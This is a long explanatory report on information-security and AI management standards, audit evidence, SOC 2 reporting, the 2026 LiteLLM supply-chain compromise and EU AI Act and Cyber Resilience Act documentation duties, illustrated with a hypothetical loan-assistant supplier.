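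The supplier can use this list in its risk assessment under clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001. One annex of ISO/IEC 27090 maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, so the team can look up the possible attacks on each item in its asset register, such as the weights file or the dataset of past applications. The team would then record a poisoned base model in the risk register, even though no vulnerability scanner will report it.

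ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it does not require anyone to keep any documents. Its title no longer makes this obvious because it omits the words "Guidance for", which were in the title of the public-comment draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025).

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system (AIMS), through which an organisation manages the responsible development and use of AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition of the 2023 text. Like ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 lists reference controls in its Annex A and requires a Statement of Applicability. It has 38 controls and, unlike ISO/IEC 27001, includes guidance on each one, in Annex B. An organisation must consider that guidance but does not have to justify departing from it.

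Certification bodies can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what those bodies must be able to do. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the text of ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in March 2026. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) gave the standards bodies of 34 countries until September 2026 to adopt it. Adoption as a European standard does not by itself make it a harmonised standard, which gives a presumption of conformity with EU law.

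Several of the 38 controls call for records that an asset register or a change log normally lacks.

Control A.4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to document the data its AI system uses. Under the guidance, the supplier would record where the past loan applications came from, when the data was last changed, and which records it used for training, validation and testing. It would also record how it labelled the data, what the data is for, how long it keeps the data, and any known or suspected biases. If one bank rarely lent to people under 25, the supplier would list that among the biases.

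Control A.7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 adds a process for recording provenance over the life of the data, including its creation, updates, validation and transfers of control. As with A.5.32, the supplier can do this for the banks' records but not for the base model's training data. The control also covers only data, so it does not require a history of the weights.

Controls A.4.4 and A.4.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover an AI system's tools and computing resources. The guidance counts machine-learning models as tooling, along with methods for preparing data, training and evaluation. For computing, it suggests recording where the system runs, what processing it needs and how the hardware affects the environment. This is a clear improvement on an asset register with a single line for the loan assistant. However, none of the 38 controls mentions a hash or version number for weights, so an organisation could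 describe its model in general terms and still argue that it had met the tooling control.

Under control A.6.2.7 of ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation determines what technical documentation each audience needs (such as users, partners and supervisory authorities) and supplies it in a suitable form. The guidance suggests documenting the system's purpose, instructions, limitations (such as acceptable error rates), design choices, information about the data, test records and changes made during operation. It also suggests a plan for failures, which could include returning to an earlier version.

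**Event logs.** Control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to decide when the AI system should keep logs, at minimum while it is in use. According to the guidance, the logs can include the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any output outside its intended range. Someone investigating a rejected loan would learn more from these logs than from an ordinary access log. The guidance does not list other details an investigator needs, such as the model version and the full prompt, so the supplier would have to choose to add them.

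**Suppliers.** Control A.10.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. Supplier management therefore covers a hosted model's behaviour. Under the guidance, if the commercial model's letters stop giving applicants the main reason for refusal, the supplier should require its provider to correct the fault. The supplier should also obtain adequate documentation from the provider. As with security terms, a small customer may not get the correction or the documentation.

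Schellman's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024) recommends starting an AI risk analysis with the five data controls in group A.7 of ISO/IEC 42001. The firm, which audits companies against such standards and so has an interest in their use, argues that ISO/IEC 27001 covers the security of AI, while bias often results from poor data management. This explanation fits the loan assistant well, since its unfair recommendations came from accurate and well-protected records of past decisions. Schellman also recommends adding ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, but the case for a third management system is weaker because ISO/IEC 42001 already has a control on data quality.

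### What the two management systems share

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 share what ISO calls the harmonised structure, which gives them identical clause numbers and titles, common definitions and much identical text. In both, clause 4.3 covers scope, 6.1.2 risk assessment, 9.2 internal audit and 9.3 management review. A company can therefore use one document-control procedure, one audit programme and one log of corrective actions for both standards, and auditors can examine both systems in a combined audit.

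The two standards have different requirements under some of these shared headings. In an ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment, the supplier looks for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies. If a fault led to 40 wrongful rejections a year, the supplier might treat it as a minor integrity problem because the banks lost little business and nobody complained. But the consequences for the 40 applicants could be serious, and the AIMS assessment has to take them into account.

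Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to determine its roles in relation to each AI system. The loan-assistant supplier has at least three roles, as developer of the fine-tuned model, provider of the assistant to banks and customer for the commercial model. Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to consider its dependencies on others when it sets its scope. Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 does not include this requirement, and the standard covers outside parties mainly in its A.10 controls.

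The largest difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI system impact assessment (clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4), which has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. The organisation must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Annex B suggests considering effects on people's legal position or life opportunities, and a refused loan can affect both. An honest impact assessment for a lending assistant would be hard to write without raising discrimination, which an ISMS could miss.

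ISO/IEC 42001 raises the subject of fairness, but it also lets each organisation set its own risk criteria. A bank that wants to know how large a gap in approval rates between groups a supplier tolerates would have to read the supplier's risk criteria as well as its certificate.

Clause 8.2 requires a risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but clause 8.4, on impact assessments, mentions only proposed changes. Read literally, the clauses would require a new risk assessment after an unannounced update to the commercial model, but not a new impact assessment. The Annex B guidance is broader and includes any significant change in how the organisation uses the system or in the system's level of automation. A sensible supplier would repeat both assessments once it noticed the update.

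Only under ISO/IEC 42001 would an auditor ask questions such as whether the training data represents the people the assistant will assess, whether a bank employee can override a recommendation, and how an applicant reports unfair treatment. Only ISO/IEC 27001 covers matters such as who can enter the server room, whether backups work and whether the company screens new staff. None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 specifically restricts who may read or overwrite a weights file. Its guidance recommends identifying threats such as data poisoning and model theft, but a company with an AIMS certificate and no ISMS could have poor protection against either.

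### The fine-tuned model in both systems

If the supplier has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the team training its loan model and now wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate too, it should first compare the two scopes. The standards share clause numbers, but this saves little work if the ISMS records do not cover the model.

The asset register lists the fine-tuned model with its owner, version, hash and classification. The supplier can add the training and evaluation methods and link the entry to the right version of the dataset, so that one record serves both the ISMS and the AIMS. The file on the loan applications can also serve both. For the ISMS, it shows that the banks permitted training on their data and how long the supplier may keep the data. For the AIMS, the supplier adds how it selected, cleaned and labelled the records.

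The ticket for each quarterly retraining is harder to share. It shows that a named person approved the new weights after the team ran the old and new models on the same past applications. If 2% of the recommendations changed, that figure might be enough for change management under A.8.32. But control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the supplier to define how it verifies and validates the system and what criteria it uses, and the guidance lists acceptable error rates and risks to individuals among the things to evaluate. An auditor of the AIMS would therefore probably want to know whose recommendations changed and whether the new ones were better.

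| Record | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Can one record serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry for the model | A.5.9 | A.4.2, A.4.4 | Yes, with training and evaluation methods added |
| Origin and permitted use of the loan applications | A.5.32, A.5.34 | A.7.3, A.7.5 | Yes, with selection and later changes added |
| Source and licence of the base model | A.5.21, A.5.32 | A.10.3 | Partly; the AIMS also needs a judgement on its behaviour |
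| Retraining ticket and test results | A.8.29, A.8.32 | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.6 | Only if the tests cover errors and affected people as well as security |
| Logs of the assistant's use | A.8.15 | A.6.2.8 | Yes, with input data and out-of-range outputs added |
| Risk register | Clause 6.1.2 | Clause 6.1.2 | Yes, with separate ratings for harm to people |
| Access reviews and vulnerability scans | A.5.18, A.8.8 | No direct equivalent | No |
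| Data-quality criteria and known biases | No direct equivalent | A.4.3, A.7.4 | No |
| Impact assessment | No direct equivalent | Clause 6.1.4, A.5.2 to A.5.5 | No |

The supplier can also keep one Statement of Applicability, provided it names the standard beside every control, because the two standards use some of the same numbers for different controls. For example, A.8.4 covers access to source code in ISO/IEC 27001 and communication of incidents in ISO/IEC 42001. The risk owners accept the remaining risk under ISO/IEC 27001, but "designated management" accepts it under ISO/IEC 42001, so one signature is enough only if the same person has both roles.

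The two systems conflict in a few places. To find out whether the model treats older applicants or an ethnic minority worse, the supplier needs to know which applicants belong to those groups, but a security team would usually prefer not to hold that information. An old training set is useful for explaining a disputed decision, but A.8.10 requires the supplier to delete information it no longer needs. Neither standard resolves these conflicts, so the supplier has to decide how much sensitive data it needs, protect it accordingly and write down its reasons, and privacy law may limit its choices.

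### Risk and impact guidance

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and notes in ISO/IEC 42001 refer readers to it for help with implementation. It describes how an organisation can analyse effects on itself, individuals and societies within one process. It also expands on the objectives and risk sources that ISO/IEC 42001 lists briefly in an annex. One of those sources is the level of automation. If a bank lets its AI assistant reject applicants directly instead of having an employee review each recommendation, an error is much more likely to affect an applicant, even though the model is unchanged.

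The first edition of ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), explains how to carry out the assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Its stated scope includes when and at which life-cycle stages to assess a system, what to document, and how to fit the assessment into an AI management system (AIMS).

The resulting document would describe the loan assistant's intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a bank using the recommendations to cut existing customers' credit limits. It would also cover benefits, predictable failures, the groups of people affected and the role of humans in each decision. A supplier can use both guidance standards without an AIMS.

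### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is much more specific. The current version, V2.1.1 of December 2025, has 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions, covering the stages from design to the disposal of models and data. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Most principles name the parties mainly responsible. Under ETSI's definitions, the supplier is a developer because it adapts a model, and whoever deploys and maintains the assistant is a system operator.

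Several requirements would produce exactly the records that ordinary ISO/IEC 27001 evidence tends to lack:

- Developers, operators and those who control the data keep an inventory of their assets and of how these depend on one another.
- Developers keep an audit trail for the models, datasets and prompts in a system.
- Developers publish hashes for any model components they make available to others.
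- Developers document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, because they may discover poisoning only after training.
- An operator that uses a poorly documented model justifies the choice in writing and assesses the risk.
- Developers and operators repeat evaluations on released models before using them, and operators tell users before updating a model.

ETSI allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments, and requires technical controls to separate those environments. This differs from the usual advice to keep sensitive data out of development, and it suits the supplier's fine-tuning.

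Some of the most useful provisions are only recommendations, such as keeping a log of changes to system prompts and, for developers, offering versioned APIs so that customers can prepare for a new model. The supplier could keep the log itself, but versioned APIs depend on the provider of the commercial model, which may have no reason to follow a voluntary standard.

The companion document ETSI TS 104 216 gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223, which is not a management-system standard. Such an assessment would provide some information about the loan assistant itself, which an ISMS certificate does not, but it would not establish compliance with EU law. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no underlying directive or regulation, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* describes a separate European draft, prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity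 of high-risk AI systems.

### Do the standards lag behind the technology?

ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a post published on IsecT's website before the standard came out, criticizes ISO's process as slow and its result as narrow. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee draft vote closed in March 2024, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's draft. Public comment in Germany ran until July 2025, and the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), followed in June 2026.

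The complaint about narrowness is that the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks, with too little coverage of design flaws, bugs, power failures, insiders and harm to anyone other than the system's owner. This would leave out several of the loan assistant's problems, including the engineer who deletes a privacy instruction while tidying a prompt template. The scope may even have narrowed before publication, since it referred to "security threats and failures" in 2024 and the published text refers to "threats and compromises".

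The same post responds that standardising anything is extremely difficult while risks and controls change daily, and that agreement among everyone involved takes about three years or more. ISO can improve a standard in later editions, and the best standards become a stable basis for a market. Stability matters particularly for audits, because a bank comparing two suppliers needs both to have worked to the same text, which would be impossible if the text changed every month.

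Established security practice also covers much of the risk. For example, restricting the connector to the applicant whose file is open limits the damage from a prompt injection, even if no standard names the attack.

Delay harms lists of threats most. The 2023 guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 gives data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as examples of AI-specific security threats, but omits prompt injection, which is among the most obvious risks for an assistant that reads text written by applicants. The management process stays current for longer, because ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both require a new risk assessment after significant changes. The narrow scope of ISO/IEC 27090 matters less to an organisation that uses all three standards, since ISO/IEC 27001 covers insiders and accidents and ISO/IEC 42001 covers drift and unfairness.

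ETSI moved faster, going from a technical specification in April 2025 to a European standard that December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the text to a UK government code of practice and to earlier guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, so others had already done much of the work of reaching agreement.

A supplier should not assume that a published standard lists every attack. For newer parts of its product, particularly agent tools that act without a person's approval, it will need sources that are updated more often, such as OWASP's guidance, and it should add what it finds there to its risk register.

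## How auditors test AI components and what they accept as evidence

The supplier of the loan assistant may have applied every control sensibly, but a bank has only the supplier's word for this until an outsider checks. *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained*, a guide from the certification body ISOQAR, describes the audit's basic principle as verifying that an organisation follows its documented system and that the system meets the standard.

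### Who checks the certifier

Anyone can issue a certificate, so certification bodies show that theirs are credible by obtaining accreditation from a body such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, which assesses them against ISO/IEC 17021-1. This standard applies to certifiers of every kind of management system and covers their competence, consistency and impartiality (IEC, 2015). For example, a certifier may not advise a client on building its management system and then certify the result. The people who carry out an audit also may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

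ISO/IEC 27006-1, from ISO (2024), adds requirements for bodies that certify an ISMS. Its annexes cover the knowledge auditors need, the time an audit should take and how to review the Annex A controls. Certifiers calculate audit time starting from the number of people working within the scope, so a company with 40 staff has the same starting figure whether it has deployed 200 models or none. The certifier can add time for the complexity of the models, but only if it knows they exist.

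The equivalent for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It has separate clauses on general and specific technical competence, on how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and on the use of outside technical experts. It also has a mandatory annex on audit time. According to BSI (2025), the British standards body, the competence criteria specify the expertise needed for each role and refer to the relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. BSI adds that certifiers must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to do accredited work on ISO/IEC 42001.

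ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023. For about nineteen months afterward, certifiers could issue certificates against it without a dedicated international standard on what their auditors should know about AI. A bank that receives a certificate from that period should ask whether the certifier has since been accredited under the rules that followed.

ISO/IEC 42006 does not apply to the supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to choose a team competent in the client's field, but an auditor who knows networks well may never have examined a training pipeline. KPMG (2025) warns in guidance on assurance reports that auditors who work from a checklist can overlook new developments at a client, including its adoption of AI.

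### The audit from stage 1 to renewal

The first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor decides whether the organisation is ready for stage 2, mainly by reading documents, including the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the results of internal audits and management reviews. If the supplier's asset register has one line for the loan assistant and none for the models inside it, stage 1 is the best time for the auditor to ask why. The auditor reports such problems as areas of concern that could become formal failures later, and the supplier has time to fix them.

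In stage 2, the auditor tests whether the management system works. For change management (A.8.32), the auditor might select last quarter's retraining and ask for its ticket. The ticket contains the name of the person who approved the release, the test results and the hash of the approved weights. The auditor then asks an engineer to compute the hash of the weights file in production. If the hashes differ, the supplier is running weights that nobody approved under that ticket.

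This test is also worth running in reverse. Starting from a ticket shows whether an approved model reached production, but asking for the ticket behind a model already in production can reveal a release that bypassed the process.

A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Retraining a model once without approval would probably be minor, while having no approval process for retraining could well be major. Several minor nonconformities with the same cause can together amount to a major one.

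Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the supplier has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the supplier's plan to correct it. A newly certified supplier can therefore still have known minor faults, which the certificate does not list. A bank that wants to know about them has to ask the supplier for the audit report.

A certificate normally lasts three years. IAS (2021), an accreditation body, explains in its training slides that the certifier must carry out surveillance audits at least once a calendar year. Amtivo, a certification body, says its auditors use these visits to check, among other things, earlier nonconformities, the effectiveness of the system and new activities. The cycle ends with a recertification audit, which Amtivo compares to stage 2 in detail and intensity.

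Surveillance visits are selective, and AI components can change much more often than the visits occur. The supplier retrains its model every quarter, or twelve times in the three years before recertification. An auditor who examines one retraining at each of two surveillance visits will have seen two of the twelve.

Customers can have some influence between visits. The IAS slides list complaints about the client and changes in legal requirements among the things a certifier can consider when planning audits. If a bank finds that the assistant's behaviour changed without notice and the supplier cannot explain why, the bank can complain to the certifier as well as to the supplier.

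### How a valid certificate can leave out the AI system

Suppose the supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers "the development and operation of the customer-support platform" at its head office, but a different department trains the loan model in another building. A salesperson attaches the certificate to a bid for the loan assistant. The certificate is genuine and the certifier did its job properly, but no auditor has ever examined the loan model's weights.

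The auditor would still have paid some attention to the model team, because ISO/IEC 27006-1 expects the certifier to ensure that the client's risk assessment covers interfaces with activities outside the scope. If the two teams share a network, for example, the auditor should ask how the support platform is protected from problems on the model team's side. But this provides evidence about the support platform's security and very little about who can overwrite the model.

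Excluding a control can have a similar effect even when the scope is broad. The supplier might include the loan assistant but exclude A.8.30, on outsourced development, because its software engineers are all employees. That reason is invalid if a contractor fine-tunes the model, but an auditor who thinks of development only as writing code could easily accept it.

A bank should therefore check whether the legal entity, sites and activities listed on the certificate cover the product it is buying. It should then ask for the version of the Statement of Applicability cited on the certificate and check whether the supplier applies the relevant controls to the model, the training data and the hosted service. IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates, can help the bank check whether the certificate is current.

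### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so they examine a sample. This works well for common faults and badly for rare ones.

The supplier has only a few models, but a large bank might have 200 in use. Suppose that 5 of these are missing from its register, and that an auditor picks 10 of the 200 at random. The first pick has a 195 in 200 chance of being a registered model. If it is, 194 of the remaining 199 are registered, and so on for ten picks:

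195/200 × 194/199 × … × 186/191 ≈ 0.77

The auditor would miss all five unregistered models about 77% of the time. Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Models sampled out of 200 | Chance of missing all 5 unregistered models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77% |
| 25 | 51% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 90 | 5% |

If an auditor samples 10 models and finds all of them registered, that is weak evidence that the register is close to complete. Even if 20 of the 200 models were unregistered, a random sample of 10 would miss all of them about a third of the time.

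These figures assume that the auditor samples from a complete list of deployed models. The obvious list to use is the bank's own register, which has 195 entries, but a sample drawn from it can never include an unregistered model. Even if the auditor checked all 195 entries and found them in order, there would still be no evidence that the register is complete.

The source of the list therefore matters more than the size of the sample. An auditor testing A.5.9 should get a second list that the register's owner did not compile, such as an export from the platform that runs the models. A short script can compare all 200 entries with the register and find the five missing ones. The export would omit a hosted model that one department pays for by credit card, so the auditor should also check network logs and supplier invoices.

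KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide to SOC 2 reports, describes the same weakness in automated compliance tools. Such a tool can confirm that encryption is on for every database it monitors, but someone still has to check that it monitors all the relevant databases.

Auditors also choose samples by judgement. Unregistered models are likely to be recent experiments that a team put into use in a hurry, so an auditor who asks for the ten newest deployments could find one sooner than by sampling at random. The percentages above would not apply to that sample, and the auditor could not use the result to estimate how many unregistered models exist.

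### What each kind of evidence can prove

An auditor can ask people questions, inspect records, watch somebody do a task, or repeat the task independently. Asking is the quickest and least reliable method. KPMG advises readers of an assurance report to challenge any conclusion that rests mainly on inquiry, without observation or inspection of evidence.

Some records are also stronger evidence than others. The ranking below runs from the weakest to the strongest evidence of whether the supplier approves each retrained model before using it.

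| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Management has adopted a rule that a person must approve new weights | That anyone follows the rule |
| Screenshot | An approval setting appeared to be on when somebody captured the screen | That the setting was on last month, or that the image is complete and genuine |
| Ticket | Somebody recorded an approval for a particular release | That the approver looked at the results, or that the approved file is the one in use |
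| Log | The system recorded a series of deployments over a period | That it recorded every deployment, or that no administrator edited the log |
| System export | Every deployment held in the system, with dates and hashes, if the auditor watches the extraction | That no model runs on some other system |
| Signed record | The holder of a certain key signed these exact contents, and nobody has changed them since | That the contents were true, or that a thief was not using the key |

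The ranking would change for a different question. A policy, for example, is the best evidence of what management intended. A signed record shows that someone gave approval, but not that they took care in giving it. The ranking also assumes records of ordinary quality. A log that administrators cannot alter is better evidence than an export that the client filtered before handing it over.

Audit evidence often fails to show that a control worked throughout a period. KPMG criticises what it calls the "test of one", in which an auditor examines a single example and concludes that the control worked the whole time. One alert from a security-monitoring tool shows that the tool produces alerts, but not that anybody dealt with them consistently. KPMG also gives the example of rules that stop programmers from changing code without review. Somebody can switch these rules off and on again, so a good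 auditor not only confirms that they are on but also looks for monitoring that would have detected this.

The same reasoning applies to the supplier's approval setting for new weights. A screenshot from the day of the audit could show the setting turned on even if an engineer had turned it off for every retraining that year. An auditor would be much more likely to detect this from a history of changes to the setting combined with an export of all deployments.

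Auditors usually get the best evidence by repeating the work. Recomputing the hash of the production weights takes very little time and doesn't require trusting the ticket. To check the model's behaviour too, the auditor could ask the supplier to rerun the model on the past applications from the release test, then compare the recommendations with the recorded ones. A management-system auditor would more often check that the supplier performed the test, had sensible limits and acted on the result.

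### SOC 2 reports and STAR for AI

In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, typically three to twelve months.

In a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant can approve the design of the supplier's retraining procedure even if the supplier has never used it. A Type 2 report for January to June would cover two retrainings, and a bank could read in it how the accountant tested the approval control and whether either release lacked an approval. KPMG argues that a report with clearly explained exceptions can give a reader more insight than one with no exceptions.

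The scope of a SOC 2 report also needs careful reading, because only one of the five categories of criteria, security, is compulsory. The others are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, is the closest of the five to the quality of the assistant's recommendations, but a supplier can leave it out and still have a valid report.

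The supplier can also leave out the controls of companies it depends on, which is called the carve-out method. The report would then name the service that the commercial model provides and list the controls the supplier assumes the model's provider has, but the accountant would not test those controls. A bank would also need the provider's own report and would have to check that both reports cover the same months.

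The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, launched in 2025, is more specific to AI because it builds on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers. Level 2 adds outside assurance, building on ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Buyers should give Level 2 more weight because nobody independent has tested the Level 1 answers. A Level 1 entry could still give a bank useful detail on model security that a certificate omits.

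| Form of assurance | Who gives it | Time covered | What the buyer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate | Certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance | A short certificate stating the scope |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Accountant | One date | A system description and an opinion on design |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accountant | A period of months | The same, plus an opinion on operation, the tests and their results |
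| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company itself | When it answers | Its answers to the questionnaire |

None of these certifies the loan assistant itself, which would need a different scheme. ISO (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can be part of wider schemes for AI products, processes or services under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO also lists a joint working group on conformity assessment schemes for AI systems.

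### The LiteLLM compromise and the Delve dispute

In March 2026, attackers distributed malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software package that lets developers call more than 100 AI models through one interface. The loan-assistant supplier could use such a package to send requests to its commercial model. TechInformed found that LiteLLM's website described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified.

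The attack began with a different product. On 19 March, an attacker used compromised credentials to publish malicious releases of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three weaknesses that let the attacker go further:

- LiteLLM had not fixed the version of Trivy it used, so its build system could fetch a compromised one.
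- All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could reach secrets meant for other steps.
- Long-lived passwords for publishing releases were stored in that environment.

On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these were designed to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the computers that installed them. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies and did not use the compromised packages.

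A customer who checked a malicious package against its hash on PyPI would have found a match, because PyPI computes the hash from whatever file the publisher uploads. LiteLLM later tested its earlier releases in a better way, by comparing the contents of each published file with the corresponding source code. It also began signing its container images, but this would not have protected anyone who installed the package from PyPI.

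The compromise coincided with a dispute over Delve, which sells software for preparing compliance audits. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver had accused the company of drafting audit tests and conclusions itself and using audit firms that approved them without genuine checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds allegations that conclusions were written before the observation periods ended and that controls were marked effective despite missing evidence.

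Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. The company attributes similar wording across reports to standard control sets, and describes the supposedly pre-filled evidence as templates that customers must review and complete. Delve later offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that on 3 April the founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

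None of this establishes that anyone fabricated evidence for LiteLLM's audits, or that a better audit would have prevented the attack. SolarWinds shows that a company can hold the usual assurances throughout a serious compromise. An auditor who followed one LiteLLM release from source code to PyPI might have noticed the stored passwords and the shared environment. Sampling approved change tickets probably would not have revealed them, and the attackers' uploads would have had no tickets because they bypassed the normal release process.

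The case does show why a buyer needs to know who tested the controls and how. If an auditor had written the conclusions before examining the evidence, even a detailed Type 2 report would be worthless, and a bank reading only that report might have no way to tell. The bank would learn more by comparing several reports from the same auditor.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) now recommends such comparisons to the reviewers who check accounting firms' work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes guidance issued in May on firms whose reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients. The article does not name Delve. Reviewers who see an elevated risk may select several engagements, often about five, and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Some similarity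 is legitimate, as Delve argues, because clients can have the same controls, but identical risk assessments for a payroll company and an AI supplier would be much harder to defend.

The AICPA is also concerned about auditors' independence from the companies that sell compliance tools. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) describes arrangements in which a tool vendor sets the audit fee, imposes a deadline, supplies most of the auditor's clients or charges the auditor for access to evidence. Any of these could give the auditor a reason to avoid displeasing the vendor. A bank can ask its supplier who chose the auditor, who set the fee and whether the auditor could obtain records directly from the supplier's systems.

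After the attack, Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* announced that LiteLLM would seek a new SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification with the help of Vanta, another compliance-software company, and would find independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* has since announced the SOC 2 report, but not a new ISO 27001 certificate.

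## Technical documentation under the EU AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

A regulator can order a supplier to hand over documents and fine it if they are false. Two EU laws specify what many of those documents must contain. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU.

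Suppose the loan-assistant supplier sells to EU banks, which use the assistant to assess individual applicants. Annex III of the AI Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the assistant is a high-risk AI system. The supplier is its provider because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. Each bank is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

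The provider writes nearly all of the technical documentation, but a bank can become the provider without intending to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a company becomes the provider when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. A bank that rebrands the assistant would take on the provider's duties, and the supplier would have to give the bank enough documentation to assess compliance.

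### The dates after the 2026 deferral

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems like this one were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards and setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

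| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act documentation of general-purpose AI models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit assessment |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other Cyber Resilience Act duties, including the technical file |
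| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I |

The supplier's two main deadlines are nine days apart, so it makes sense to prepare both files as one project.

A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the new duties unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. The supplier could therefore sell one copy in November 2027 and continue selling the same design without an AI Act file. Quarterly retraining makes this plan risky because the regulation does not specify whether new weights from an unchanged training process are a change of design. A regulator could reasonably argue that they are, since the weights determine the recommendations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in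 any case.

The Cyber Resilience Act similarly exempts products already on the market, but not from its reporting duty, which has applied to them since September 2026.

### What the AI Act file contains

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write the technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may supply the same elements on a simplified form that the Commission must produce.

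The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which has nine items:

1. A general description of the system. It covers the purpose, the provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier versions, other systems it interacts with, software versions and update requirements, the forms in which the provider sells it, the hardware it runs on, the user interface and the instructions for use. If the system is part of a physical product, the provider adds photographs or illustrations.
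2. A detailed description of the system's elements and how the provider developed them.
3. Information on how the system performs and how people control it, including its limitations, its accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and the input data it needs.
4. An explanation of why the chosen performance metrics suit this system.
5. A detailed description of the risk management system that Article 9 requires.
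6. The relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life.
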